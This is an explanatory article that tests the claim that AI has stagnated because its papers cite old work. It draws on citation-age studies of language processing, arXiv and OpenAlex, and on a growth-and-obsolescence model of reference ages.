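# Is AI progress exponential or stalled? What citation patterns and capability measurements show

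## The claim of stagnation and how it could be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that normally take human thought, such as translating a text or writing a program. Most recent work centres on large language models, which developers first train to predict text and then refine, often by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

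People disagree about how fast these models are improving. Some hold that AI is advancing exponentially, by a constant percentage per year, and that the advance comes from scaling, which means using more computing power, more data and larger models with largely the same method. Others hold that progress is slowing or has stopped. The dispute was active in November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, summarized the latest report of Stanford's hundred-year study of AI as finding that scaling is hitting limits. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, then accepted that AI is impressive but argued that the popular exponential charts greatly overstate what it can do in real research work. Two weeks after Constantin's piece, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, cited figures according to which OpenAI's models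 had improved at predicting unseen data about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before.

### The argument from old citations

One argument for the slowdown view starts from the publication record. In steps, it runs:

1. AI papers mostly cite old work.
2. In a field that was advancing exponentially, papers would mostly cite new work, because new results would keep overtaking old ones.
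3. So AI is not advancing exponentially. It is stagnating.

The argument appears mainly in commentary, usually without any counting. *Is AI Really Slowing Down?*, a late 2024 article in the newsletter TheWhiteBox, comes close to it. The article notes that AI papers are multiplying, then dates the parts inside ChatGPT: multilayer perceptrons (stacked layers of simple artificial neurons) to 1958, self-attention to 2014, residual connections to 2015, and the transformer, the network design that combined such parts, to 2017. It concludes that AI has had "no meaningful breakthroughs" in at least seven years. *Progress in AI seems like it's accelerating* (2017) also argued from the age of components, tracing nearly every advance to one breakthrough three decades old. Neither piece bases its argument on a count of references.

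Each step can fail on its own. Step 1 is counting, but step 2 is a guess about how researchers choose their references, and specialists in bibliometrics, the quantitative study of publications and citations, don't all interpret old references the same way. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, take a young bibliography as a sign of a dynamic field where knowledge dates quickly, which is roughly step 2. Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten Knowledge*, treat references spread over many years as a sign that researchers read widely, and they think a dramatic drop in citations of older work should make researchers ask whether they still read enough of it. On their view, plenty of old references could be a sign of health.

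Step 3 does not follow even if the first two steps are true. They would show only that AI is not growing exponentially, and a field can make useful progress for decades without exponential growth. If AI papers turned out to cite mostly recent work, step 1 would be false and the argument would fail, but exponential progress would still need separate evidence, because researchers can follow up on new papers that lead nowhere.

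### Ideas, papers and capabilities

Much of the confusion comes from the word "progress", which people use to mean new ideas, published papers, or capabilities (what the best models can do). Citations are direct evidence about what researchers publish and read, indirect evidence about ideas, and very indirect evidence about capabilities.

The number of papers can grow much faster than the number of ideas. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) reports that papers in the AI category of the preprint server arXiv have more than quadrupled in recent years, a major outlier among the large categories, but researchers probably don't have four times as many good ideas. Physics World's *Knowledge grows step-by-step despite the exponential growth of papers, finds study* (2024) describes an attempt to measure this gap for science as a whole. Physicists in China and the US analyzed 213 million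 papers from 1800 to 2020 and used the citations between them to compute an index of how much knowledge the literature contained. The number of publications grew exponentially, while the index grew linearly. The index is only one way of defining knowledge, and Xiangyi Meng, a network scientist who wasn't involved in the study, suspected that knowledge actually grows slightly faster than linearly.

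Capabilities can also improve while the underlying ideas change little or not at all. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* says it can reasonably be argued that every mechanism behind the big breakthroughs in language models existed by the 1990s. It also grants that the models get smarter, faster and cheaper every year, and credits new sources of training data. The transformer is an old idea that new systems still use. Almost every leading model released in 2026 contains one, according to TheSequence's *The Age of Research Is Overrated. AI Engineering Is Winning* (2026). Measuring progress by basic architecture would therefore have shown little since 2017. Yet AI systems went from slightly above chance in 2023 to better than human experts by 2025 on a benchmark (a standard test) of PhD-level science questions, according to *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working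 paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

A new idea can also fail to improve capability. The Freethink article describes researchers who spent a year or so trying hundreds of variations on a different architecture, the state-space model, and ended up with a model that performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data.

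Some complaints that sound like reports of a stall are only about ideas. Llion Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, told a conference in October 2025 that money and talent had narrowed AI research, with three or four groups often working on the same thing. But his complaint assumes that capabilities are strong. According to VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers*, he explained that the current technology is so powerful and flexible that people have stopped looking for something better.

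### Exponential, linear and S-shaped growth

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period, so the doubling time is constant. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. An S-curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve, looks exponential at first. After its inflection point, the gains per period shrink, and the curve levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

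All three quantities in this table start at 1. The exponential one doubles every year, the linear one gains 8 a year, and the S-curve almost doubles each year at first but cannot exceed 100.

| Year | Exponential | Linear | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 17 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 33 | 14 |
| 6 | 64 | 49 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 65 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 81 | 91 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 97 | 98 |

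At year 4 the exponential is at 16 and the S-curve is at 14, so someone with only a few noisy measurements up to that year could not tell which curve they were on. The S-curve gains the most between years 6 and 8, when it passes its inflection point. A quantity that has just passed its inflection point is therefore far from stalled.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the data support an S-curve about as well as an exponential, and they concede that data alone cannot in general rule out either. They also show how several S-curves can combine into roughly exponential growth. If overall capability is the product of several technologies, each on its own S-curve and each taking off as the one before it flattens, capability keeps growing at a gradually falling rate until the last technology levels off. If AI works like this, a plateau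 in one method is weak evidence of a general stall, but continued growth depends on somebody finding the next method in time.

### The same improvement in two units

The shape of a growth curve also depends on the unit. Suppose a test has ten problems, and a skilled person needs 1 minute for the first, 2 minutes for the second, 4 for the third, and so on up to 512 for the tenth. A hypothetical series of models solves only the first problem in year 0 and one more each year. After year 9 the models keep improving in the same way, on longer tasks that the test does not include.

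| Year | Longest task the model can finish | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 minute | 10% |
| 3 | 8 minutes | 40% |
| 6 | 64 minutes | 70% |
| 9 | 512 minutes | 100% |
| 12 | 4,096 minutes | 100% |

Ability doubles every year when measured in minutes, but the same models' test scores rise linearly, by ten points a year, and then stop rising. Neither measure is the "real" one, so a claim that AI is growing exponentially is incomplete unless it names the unit. METR, the evaluation group where Cotra and Denain published their analysis, uses a unit like the one in the middle column, called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

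Percentage scores can mislead both sides. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a blog post from March 2026, criticizes a set of charts by Ethan Mollick, a professor of management. Mollick had fitted an exponential curve to scores on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. The curve had a doubling time of 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March, so it would have passed 100% around 21 April. The criticism is fair, since a score can't exceed 100%. But the post then makes the opposite mistake by treating the charts as evidence that AI itself is on an S-curve. A score with a ceiling has to flatten eventually, whether or not the models keep improving, as it does in the invented test.

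Real measurements disagree in much the same way. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity carries the same information as pretraining loss, the model's average prediction error. Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but notes that it leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Those gains can be large. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss, so loss alone would have suggested a stall, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning.

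Price is another measure of progress. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* estimates that the cost of a given level of intelligence has fallen about 40-fold per year. A steady fall at that rate is exponential even if the best model never improves.

### How to measure the age of references

Testing step 1 takes a definition of "old". Singh and colleagues and Nguyen and Eger use the same basic measures:

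- The **citation age** is the publication year of the citing paper minus that of the cited paper.
- The **mean citation age** of a paper is the sum of its citation ages divided by the number of its references. For a field in a given year, it is the average of these means over all the field's papers from that year.
- The **share of old citations** is the fraction of references that are ten or more years older than the citing paper.

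Suppose a paper from 2024 cites five works, from 2023, 2022, 2020, 2017 and 1998. The citation ages are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 26 years, so the mean citation age is 40 / 5 = 8 years. Only the 1998 work is at least ten years old, so the share of old citations is 1/5, or 20%.

Replacing that one reference with a work from 2018 lowers the mean age from 8 years to 4 and the share of old citations to zero. The median, the middle value when the ages are sorted, is 4 years in both cases, which is why Nguyen and Eger report it alongside the mean.

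The field average gives every paper equal weight, regardless of how many references it has. If the field's only other paper in 2024 had twenty references, all of them three years old, the field's mean citation age would be (8 + 3) / 2 = 5.5 years. Averaging all 25 references together would give 4 years.

The example also shows that "mostly old" is ambiguous. Four of the five references are less than ten years old, even though their mean age of 8 years may sound old. With the ten-year cutoff, step 1 is true only if more than half of citations are old.

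### Which observations would count

If AI had run out of new ideas and researchers kept citing the same works in the same proportions, the mean citation age would rise by one year per calendar year. If researchers instead spread their references evenly over the field's whole past, the mean would be half the field's age and would rise by six months per year. A rise close to one year per year would support the stagnation claim. A steady or falling mean would count against it, since researchers would have to keep finding newer work to cite, though they can have reasons for citing new papers that have little to do with progress.

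Capabilities need a separate test, and Hobbs and colleagues offer a usable one. In their "progress stalls" scenario, the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025, no innovation on the scale of the transformer arrives, and the length of task that AI can finish levels off at about double its 2025 value. They compare this to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at around 500 knots. In "progress slows", task length keeps growing but each doubling takes 30% longer. In the other two scenarios, progress continues at its rapid pace or accelerates. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also sorts futures by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off, but has no category for a complete halt.

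Evidence for a stall in capabilities would be successive leading models failing to beat their predecessors on several measures with room for improvement, over a period well beyond the usual gap between releases. Scores stuck near 100% on one test would not be enough, nor would a flat pretraining loss while reinforcement learning was still adding ability. Continued gains on measures with room for improvement would count against a stall, however old the methods behind them. Testing whether those gains are exponential requires tracking the doubling time in a stated unit. A constant doubling time supports exponential growth, while a steadily lengthening one supports a slowdown.

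## How old the references in AI papers are

Three research teams have counted citations on a large scale, and all found that AI papers tend to cite recent work, more so than they did around 2014. This contradicts the first step of the stagnation argument, which says that AI papers mostly cite old work. The teams' numbers differ because they used different databases and defined AI differently.

### Language processing since 1965

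Singh and colleagues studied citations in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. They used Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific literature, to find the references of 71,568 papers published from 1965 to 2021 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of the field's main conferences, workshops and journals. About 62% of the cited works had appeared within five years before the paper citing them, and about 17% were more than ten years old when cited. The mean citation age was 6.01 years.

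The most common citation age was one year, and beyond that the number of citations halved roughly every four years. Journal articles cited somewhat older work than conference papers did, with a mean age of 7.16 years against 5.91. Singh and colleagues attribute at least part of that gap to the 6 to 18 months that journals usually take to publish a submission. AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, so publication delay probably explains some of the difference between AI and journal-based fields.

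The paper that introduced BERT, an influential language model from Google, is close to the middle of the collection, with 56 references that have a mean age of 6.14 years. One reference, a 1953 article on measuring readability, adds more than a year to that mean.

From 1990 to 2014, language-processing papers cited increasingly old work, except for a dip in citation age around the turn of the century. By 2014, about 30% of their references were at least ten years old. That share then fell to about 17.5% by 2021, the lowest on record. (The all-years figure of 17% is lower still, presumably because it leaves out references that are exactly ten years old.) The typical paper's mean citation age fell by nearly 2.5 years between 2014 and 2021.

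Before the reversal, language processing had followed the same trend as the rest of science. Singh and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Verstak and colleagues, who found that the share of older references rose between 1990 and 2013 in seven of nine fields, reaching 28% in computer science. So the first step of the argument was more accurate in 2014 than it is now, although even then about 70% of references in language processing were less than ten years old. Those relatively old bibliographies were not a sign of a stall, either, because deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, was about to transform the field.

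Reference lists in AI papers grew by about 42% between 2014 and 2021. The number of references at least ten years old fell a little, while the number of newer ones rose by about two thirds. If an average paper had 20 references in 2014, about 6 of them were at least ten years old and 14 were newer. By 2021 an average paper would have had about 28 references, 5 of them old and 23 newer.

Within the field, papers on long-established problems, such as aligning the words of a sentence with those of its translation, cite older work than papers on language models or question answering. Papers that later became highly cited tended to have references from a narrower and more recent span of years. This pattern was strong among papers from the 2000s and early 2010s but absent among those from the 1990s.

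The ACL Anthology covers only one branch of AI. It leaves out major machine-learning conferences such as ICML and ICLR, as well as most work in languages other than English.

### AI and other fields on arXiv

To find out whether language processing was a special case, Nguyen and Eger collected about 300,000 papers posted on arXiv between January 2013 and December 2022 and took their references from Semantic Scholar. The papers span 15 subject categories, with four in AI, four in the rest of computer science, and seven in other disciplines. For each of those other disciplines, they picked the category with the most papers, so "mathematics" means the analysis of partial differential equations, and "particle physics" means the branch that connects theory with experiments.

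The table gives the mean citation age in years for eight of the categories.

| Category | 2013 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Change, 2013 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 10.90 | 6.30 | 6.13 | 6.15 | −44% |
| Computer vision | 9.54 | 5.94 | 5.82 | 5.93 | −38% |
| Machine learning | 10.91 | 7.68 | 7.46 | 7.61 | −30% |
| General AI | 17.61 | 8.31 | 7.33 | 7.24 | −59% |
| Computer networking | 7.33 | 6.85 | 6.66 | 6.77 | −8% |
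| Data structures and algorithms | 12.95 | 14.37 | 14.08 | 14.23 | +10% |
| Mathematics | 14.93 | 16.48 | 16.50 | 17.17 | +15% |
| Particle physics | 10.34 | 13.08 | 13.14 | 13.66 | +32% |

If language-processing papers had kept citing the same references, the mean age of those references would have risen from 10.9 years in 2013 to 19.9 in 2022. If the references had been spread evenly over the field's past, the mean would have risen to about 15.4 years. The actual mean in 2022 was 6.15 years. Even in mathematics and particle physics, the mean rose by only about three and four months per year, respectively, well below both benchmarks.

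The mean age of references in AI papers was nearly flat from 2020 to 2022. In language processing, vision and machine learning, it changed by 0.15 years or less over the two years and rose slightly in the second. It kept falling only in the general AI category. Nguyen and Eger suspected that the mean age could not fall much further, though they expected the excitement over ChatGPT to lower it again in 2023.

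Researchers still shifted to citing newer work during the flat years. The average work cited in language processing papers dated from late 2013 for papers published in 2020 and from late 2015 for those published in 2022.

The general AI category exaggerates the overall decline. Its mean citation age fell by more than five years between 2013 and 2014, while the number of submissions dropped from 1,383 to 663. Most likely, somebody uploaded a large batch of much older papers in 2013, which then counted as new papers with very old references. Nguyen and Eger's main result, that citation age in AI roughly halved from above 12 years to below 7, includes this category. The average of the other three categories falls from about 10.5 years to 6.6, a drop of 37% instead of 45%.

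The median citation age followed a similar pattern, falling from 7.5 years to 3 in language processing and from 7 to 4 in vision and machine learning. In mathematics it rose from 10 to 12. So by 2022, about half the references in a typical AI paper were no more than three or four years old.

Nguyen and Eger have some evidence that AI papers build on recent work. A defender of the stagnation argument could otherwise say that the papers mention a lot of recent work in passing but build on the old. Semantic Scholar labels certain references as highly influential, mainly according to how often the citing paper returns to them and what it says around them. Across all fields, these references were on average 0.8 years newer than the rest. In computer vision in 2022, their mean age was 5.10 years, against 5.93 for all references. The label comes from software and is only a rough guide to what a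 paper depends on.

Nguyen and Eger also report the share of references that are at least ten years old, but those figures are hard to believe. For mathematics in 2013, they report a share of 17% but a median citation age of 10 years, which implies that about half of a typical paper's references were at least ten years old. Their shares for AI are similarly low, under 5% in 2022, and are best ignored. The mean and median ages do not have this problem, but they are affected by errors in Semantic Scholar's data. When Nguyen and Eger checked a sample by hand, they found missing and wrongly assigned references, especially for older publications.

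Some other fields also have young references. The mean reference age in networking papers was 6.77 years in 2022, lower than in machine learning papers, and in cryptography and security papers it was 7.59 years. But networking had been at about that level since 2013, while the AI categories started at 9.5 years or more.

### Twenty fields of science

The widest comparison comes from Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Citation Amnesia*. They used OpenAlex, an open database of about 240 million papers, and sampled 1% of the papers in each of 20 broad fields, from 1980 to 2023. They also took samples from language processing and machine learning. This is how the mean citation ages compare for a selection of fields:

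| Field | Mean citation age, 1980 to 2023 (years) |
|---|---|
| Language processing | 9.44 |
| Medicine | 9.47 |
| Engineering | 9.53 |
| Machine learning | 9.63 |
| Chemistry | 10.03 |
| Computer science as a whole | 10.14 |
| Physics | 10.75 |
| Mathematics | 11.52 |
| Philosophy | 11.69 |
| History | 14.90 |

Language processing has the youngest references, but the difference from medicine and engineering is smaller than the margin of error, which is about 0.14 years for each field. Over the whole four decades, AI was one of several fields that cited fairly recent work, and the gap between it and the others widened later.

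The figure of 9.44 years is much higher than the roughly 6 years in the other two studies, partly because it averages over 43 years, including the years around 2014 when references were oldest. That can't fully explain the gap, since Singh and colleagues also pooled several decades and got 6.01 years.

The rest probably comes from how broadly OpenAlex defines language processing. It puts that label on about 965,000 papers, more than 13 times as many as the ACL Anthology holds, and the same paper can also belong to linguistics or psychology. The label therefore covers a lot of work at the edges of the field, much of it presumably published in slower journals. The ACL Anthology and arXiv are better guides to the age of references in core AI research. OpenAlex is more useful for ranking fields, because the same method applies to all of them.

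Wahle and colleagues also disagree with Nguyen and Eger about the rest of science. Nguyen and Eger found that references in established fields were getting older, but Wahle and colleagues found that the share of references more than ten years old has declined in many fields. That share peaked in linguistics in 2015, in mathematics in 2017, and in psychology and sociology around 2020.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Nguyen and Eger compared 2013 with 2022, while Wahle and colleagues measured the drop from each field's highest point, and a field can fall from a 2019 peak and still be above its 2013 level. The drops outside AI are also small, averaging 2.2% across the 20 fields. The two teams studied different papers, too. Nguyen and Eger used a single arXiv category to represent all of mathematics and included no psychology or humanities. One of their categories outside computer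 science, signal processing, did decline, from 9.28 years in 2018 to 8.22 in 2022. Both teams found the clearest fall in AI, but they disagree about whether other fields rose or fell slightly.

Wahle and colleagues report a 12.8% fall from the peak in language processing, but it is unclear what fell. In their summary, and again where they adjust for the growing number of papers, they apply the figure to citation age. Elsewhere they apply it to the share of references more than ten years old. These different quantities are unlikely to have both fallen by exactly 12.8%. It is also unclear whether the figure is a relative change or a number of percentage points, which makes a large difference to the size of the effect. In the ACL Anthology, the share of old references fell from about 30% to 17.5%, a drop of 12.5 percentage points, or about 42% in relative terms. The decline is clear, but the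 12.8% should not be quoted as a precise measure of either quantity.

Their charts show that from 1990 onwards, the share of references more than ten years old stays between roughly 20% and 45% in language processing, machine learning and all four of their broad groups of sciences and humanities. Even in the humanities as a group, most references are no more than ten years old.

### Which old works AI papers cite

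Some of the old references in AI papers come from outside AI. According to Wahle and colleagues, language-processing papers mostly cite computer science from the previous 4 to 10 years, but the work they cite from other fields is more often 10 to 20 years old. Their references to mathematics and linguistics are about 13 years old on average, while those to engineering average 4.1 years. Citing a decades-old theorem alongside last year's models raises a paper's mean citation age, but the theorem's age has no bearing on whether AI is advancing.

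Wahle and colleagues also checked whether language-processing researchers keep citing the same old papers. They ranked papers from one period by the citations they received in a later period, ranked them again by citations from the period after that, and measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order had not changed, and 0 would mean that the first ranking did not help predict the second. The correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.46. The analysis left out papers with fewer than ten citations, so rarely cited papers do not explain the low values. If researchers had kept citing the same papers, the correlations should have been far higher.

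### Studies from 2025

Two later studies look at narrower groups of AI papers. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) examined research on reward models, which score another model's answers to provide the training signal in reinforcement learning. Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per year from 2021 to 2025 and compared them with papers on evaluation metrics (an older line of research on scoring generated text) and papers on using a language model as a judge.

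Papers published in 2025 on reward models cited works with a mean age of 3.6 years, and 62.2% of their citations went to papers less than two years old. Papers on evaluation metrics cited older works, with a mean age of 5.0 years and 46.8% of citations going to papers less than two years old. The mean for papers on language models as judges was 3.8 years, but it was based on only a few dozen papers.

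These numbers are very low, even for AI. If 62.2% of citations go to work less than two years old and the overall mean is still 3.6 years, the remaining citations must average between 6 and 10 years. A typical bibliography thus combines many very recent papers with fewer, older ones.

The result doesn't carry over to AI as a whole, because reward models of the current kind became popular only in the past five years or so and there are few older papers on them to cite. The evaluation-metrics papers are a better comparison with the rest of AI because their topic has a long history. Their reference age of 5.0 years is still below all the arXiv figures for 2022. Gehrmann takes the numbers as a sign that reward-model research is moving fast, but also that its researchers overlook useful earlier work on the same problem under another name.

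The second study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, December 2025), grouped 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences by the funding their authors acknowledged. For 2018 to 2022, the mean citation age was 4.79 years for industry-funded papers and 4.92 for papers with other funding. For papers without funding, it was 5.08 in the study's table and 5.03 in its text.

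Gnewuch and Ruas describe this as a larger recency bias in industry-funded work. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, at three to four months between the extremes. Wahle and colleagues had earlier reported a much wider gap, with mean ages of 5 to 7 years for selected companies and up to about 12 for universities. Much of that gap probably exists because universities also publish in fields like history and mathematics. It nearly disappears among papers at the same conferences, so corporate funding is not the main reason AI papers cite recent work.

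Papers at the leading AI conferences cite even newer work than AI papers in general. Their mean citation age was around 5 years for every kind of funding, lower than in any of the four AI categories on arXiv in the same period.

### The gap after 2022

Gnewuch and Ruas published their study in late 2025, but its data end in 2022, as do Nguyen and Eger's. Wahle and colleagues' data end in 2023. No published study appears to measure citation age for AI as a whole from 2023 to 2026, when chatbots came into general use and AI publishing grew fastest. Gehrmann's figures reach 2025, but they cover only three small topics.

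*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. It found that the number of references per computer science paper had been growing and now seems to be levelling off, but the number of references doesn't show how old they are.

In *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) measured the age of references for 71,133 authors across all of science. They compared authors whose abstracts showed fewer signs of AI-assisted writing than expected with those whose abstracts showed at least as many as expected. In 2025 and 2026, the first group's references had a mean age of 10.60 years, almost the same as before 2023. The second group's mean had fallen from 9.75 years before 2023 to 9.01. These figures come from OpenAlex, where ages run higher,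 so they can't be compared directly with the 6 to 7.6 years for AI papers on arXiv. But they suggest that science in general has not suddenly shifted towards citing older work.

*MIRAI* (2026), a project on predicting which research will have high impact, built a citation graph of nearly 3 million arXiv papers up to April 2026, almost the whole archive. Researchers could use it to calculate an up-to-date series of citation ages, but the figures would be too low. The graph includes only references from one arXiv paper to another, and arXiv opened in 1991, so most of the oldest references are missing.

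Interpreting new data would also be harder than it was for 2022, because language models now help to choose references. In the experiments in *Citing Less Critically* (2026), models picked older works than human authors had cited in the same places. The gap was widest, about three years for some models, where a paper contrasts its results with someone else's. It persisted when the comparison covered only works from before 2024, so the models' lack of information about the latest papers does not fully explain it. If researchers let models choose their references, the mean citation age could rise without any change in the research. However, Chen and colleagues found that authors with more signs of AI assistance cite newer work, though those authors already did so before 2023.

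Data from the missing years is unlikely to show that AI papers mostly cite old work. If language-processing researchers had kept citing the same works in the same proportions after 2021 and ignored everything newer, only the references that were already at least five years old in 2021 would be at least ten years old by 2026. That is about 40% of references according to Singh and colleagues' figures for all years, which overstate how old references were in 2021, so most references would still be less than ten years old.

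The first step of the argument is therefore false by the ten-year standard. In language processing, where the evidence is best, more than four in five references were less than ten years old in 2021. The claim is true only if "old" means more than about three or four years. By that standard, nearly every other field cites a larger share of old work than AI does, though a few, such as networking, cite work about as recent.

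## Why the age of references can change without any change in progress

The age of references depends heavily on how fast papers accumulate, and papers can accumulate at any speed, regardless of their value. This weakens the second step of the stagnation argument, which is that papers in an exponentially advancing field would mostly cite new work.

### A model of growth and obsolescence

Suppose authors ignore the age of papers and are equally likely to cite any paper that exists. Ghaffari and Wilson (2023), in *A model for reference list length of scholarly articles*, analysed this case. References still tend to be recent, because in a growing literature most papers are recent. With exponential growth, the mean citation age follows in three steps:

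1. If the literature grows at a continuous rate g, its size a years ago was e^(−ga) times its present size.
2. Authors choose at random, so e^(−ga) is also the share of references that are at least a years old.
3. Adding up these shares over all ages (the integral of e^(−ga) from zero to infinity) gives the mean citation age, which is 1/g.

The continuous rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At 5% growth a year, g = ln 1.05 ≈ 0.049, so the mean citation age is about 20 years. At 30% growth a year, g = ln 1.3 ≈ 0.26, and the mean is about 4 years.

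Real authors may also prefer newer papers. Obsolescence is the rate at which a paper's chance of being cited falls as it ages, apart from the effect of the growing number of newer papers. If that chance falls at a continuous rate d, the share in step 2 becomes e^(−(g+d)a) and the mean citation age becomes 1/(g+d).

| Yearly growth of the literature | Obsolescence | Mean citation age | References at least ten years old |
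|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 20.5 years | 61% |
| 30% | none | 3.8 years | 7% |
| 22% | none | 5.0 years | 14% |
| 5% | appeal halves every 4.6 years | 5.0 years | 14% |

Step 2 is therefore wrong as a general rule. Even if every paper added the same amount of progress, a field advancing exponentially at 5% a year could cite mostly old work. When older papers are as likely to be cited as newer ones, most references are less than ten years old only if the literature doubles in under ten years, which takes growth of more than 7% a year. A field that produced useless papers at a rapidly growing rate would have very young references.

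In the model, steady exponential growth also keeps the citation age constant. A literature that grows by 30% a year for decades has a mean citation age of about 4 years throughout. In the model, ages fall only if growth or obsolescence speeds up, so steady growth would not produce the fall in AI citation ages since 2014.

Young fields are an exception. No paper can be older than its field, so the mean age of references starts low and climbs towards 1/g. This is presumably why Leo Egghe's 2010 model, described in *Citation models and research evaluation* (Traag, 2022), produced rising citation ages from exponential growth and random citing alone.

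### Growth and obsolescence look the same in a reference list

The mean age of citations isn't enough to tell whether a literature is growing fast or its papers become obsolete quickly. A mean of 5 years is consistent with fast growth and no obsolescence, but also with slow growth and rapid obsolescence.

Librarians ran into this problem decades ago when deciding which journals to keep. Traag retells an example from Maurice Line's 1970 work in which the median citation age is 7 years and the literature is growing by 5% a year. Papers then take almost 14 years to lose half their use, but a librarian who ignored the growth might conclude that they take only 7. *Modeling the obsolescence of research literature in disciplinary journals* (2022) notes that another researcher, Brookes, objected in 1970 that measuring obsolescence in a growing literature is harder than Line's correction suggests.

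One way to separate growth in the number of papers from the rate d is to count the citations individual papers receive each year after publication. In the model, as long as reference lists stay the same length, the growing number of citing papers exactly offsets the growing number of papers competing for their references, so citations to a given paper fall at the rate d however fast the number of papers grows.

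*Attention decay in science* (Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues, 2015) found that papers' citations have been decaying faster over the years. But when time was measured in papers published instead of years, the rate of decay hardly depended on the period. If attention works like that, papers become obsolete faster as more are published each year, and citation ages can keep falling even under steady growth. The model's prediction of a constant age would then be too simple, but citation age still wouldn't be a better measure of progress, since the cause would be the number of papers.

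Papers can also become obsolete without any progress. Traag lists several reasons why authors stop citing a paper, only some of which involve an advance. Better work may have replaced it, it may have been wrong, or researchers may have lost interest in the whole approach. Its idea may also have become common knowledge, as with the Nash equilibrium in game theory, which is still in use but which authors can use without citing Nash.

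### How well the model describes real citations

*Long-term variations in the aging of scientific literature* (Larivière, Archambault and Gingras, 2007) measured the age of references in the natural sciences, engineering and medicine from 1900 to 2004. During both world wars, researchers published fewer papers, and the age of their references rose because they relied more on pre-war work. The mean age then fell during the rapid growth after 1945. From about 1975, as growth slowed, it rose again in the natural sciences and engineering. Over the century, the mean age of cited papers roughly tracked the mean age of all existing papers, as it would if researchers picked their references at random.

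Larivière and colleagues also suggested that the ageing of references since the 1970s showed that science was in a quieter period without major revolutions. This resembles the stagnation argument and has the same weakness. If slower growth in the number of papers explains the ageing, as they argue, the ageing is not additional evidence that discovery has slowed.

Ghaffari and Wilson's test is less convincing. They sampled 30 articles from 2016 in each of four fields and counted only references published since 2006. The model predicted mean ages between 4.6 and 5.7 years, and the sample means were between 4.7 and 5.4. But when references can be at most ten years old, almost any fairly even spread gives a mean near 5. The model also predicted that economics would have the youngest references, but it had the oldest.

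Their version of the model also wrongly implies that reference lists grow as fast as the literature. They acknowledge that the lists grew more slowly than the literature during the exponential growth before the 1980s. This does not affect the formula for the mean age, which is the same if authors pick a fixed number of papers at random.

*The Memory of Science* (Pan, Petersen and colleagues, 2016), which analysed 32.6 million publications from 1965 to 2012, raises a more serious problem. The number of publications grew steadily, by about 4% a year. If citation habits had also stayed constant, the spread of reference ages should not have changed. Instead, the share of references to work between about 6 and 50 years old rose by an average of 25%, while the shares for newer and much older work fell. Growth affects the age of references, but habits or tools must have changed too.

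### Testing the model on arXiv papers

Ghaffari and Wilson thought it would be interesting to try the model on a fast-growing modern field. Nguyen and Eger published paper counts that make this possible for AI. For each category, the table compares the mean citation age they measured with the age calculated from the category's growth between 2013 and 2022 alone.

| arXiv category | Papers in 2013 | Papers in 2022 | g | Predicted age, 1/g | Measured age, 2022 |
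|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 219 | 7,133 | 0.39 | 2.6 years | 6.15 years |
| Computer vision | 662 | 14,625 | 0.34 | 2.9 years | 5.93 years |
| Machine learning | 696 | 13,754 | 0.33 | 3.0 years | 7.61 years |
| Computer networking | 778 | 1,313 | 0.058 | 17.2 years | 6.77 years |
| Data structures and algorithms | 704 | 1,237 | 0.063 | 16.0 years | 14.23 years |

The number of language-processing papers grew about 32-fold, so authors choosing among them at random would have cited papers averaging only 2.6 years old. The papers they actually cited were more than twice as old on average. Taken literally, the model fits only if obsolescence is negative, meaning that authors prefer older papers to newer ones.

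A likelier explanation is that arXiv's growth rate is the wrong one to use. Authors also cite older conference papers and work in mathematics and linguistics. Most of this literature is outside this arXiv category, and it grows more slowly. If a fifth of references averaged 20 years old and the rest averaged 2.6 years, the overall mean would be about 6.1 years.

The 32-fold increase also includes researchers who already worked in the field and just started posting on arXiv. Nguyen and Eger raise this problem for economics, where researchers may not have commonly used arXiv before 2018. For language processing, they also measure growth by submissions to the field's main ACL conferences, which rose from 664 to 3,378 over the same nine years. That makes g about 0.18 and the predicted age 5.5 years, close to the measured 6.15. So growth alone may explain most of why the references are so recent,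 but how much it explains depends on how one measures growth.

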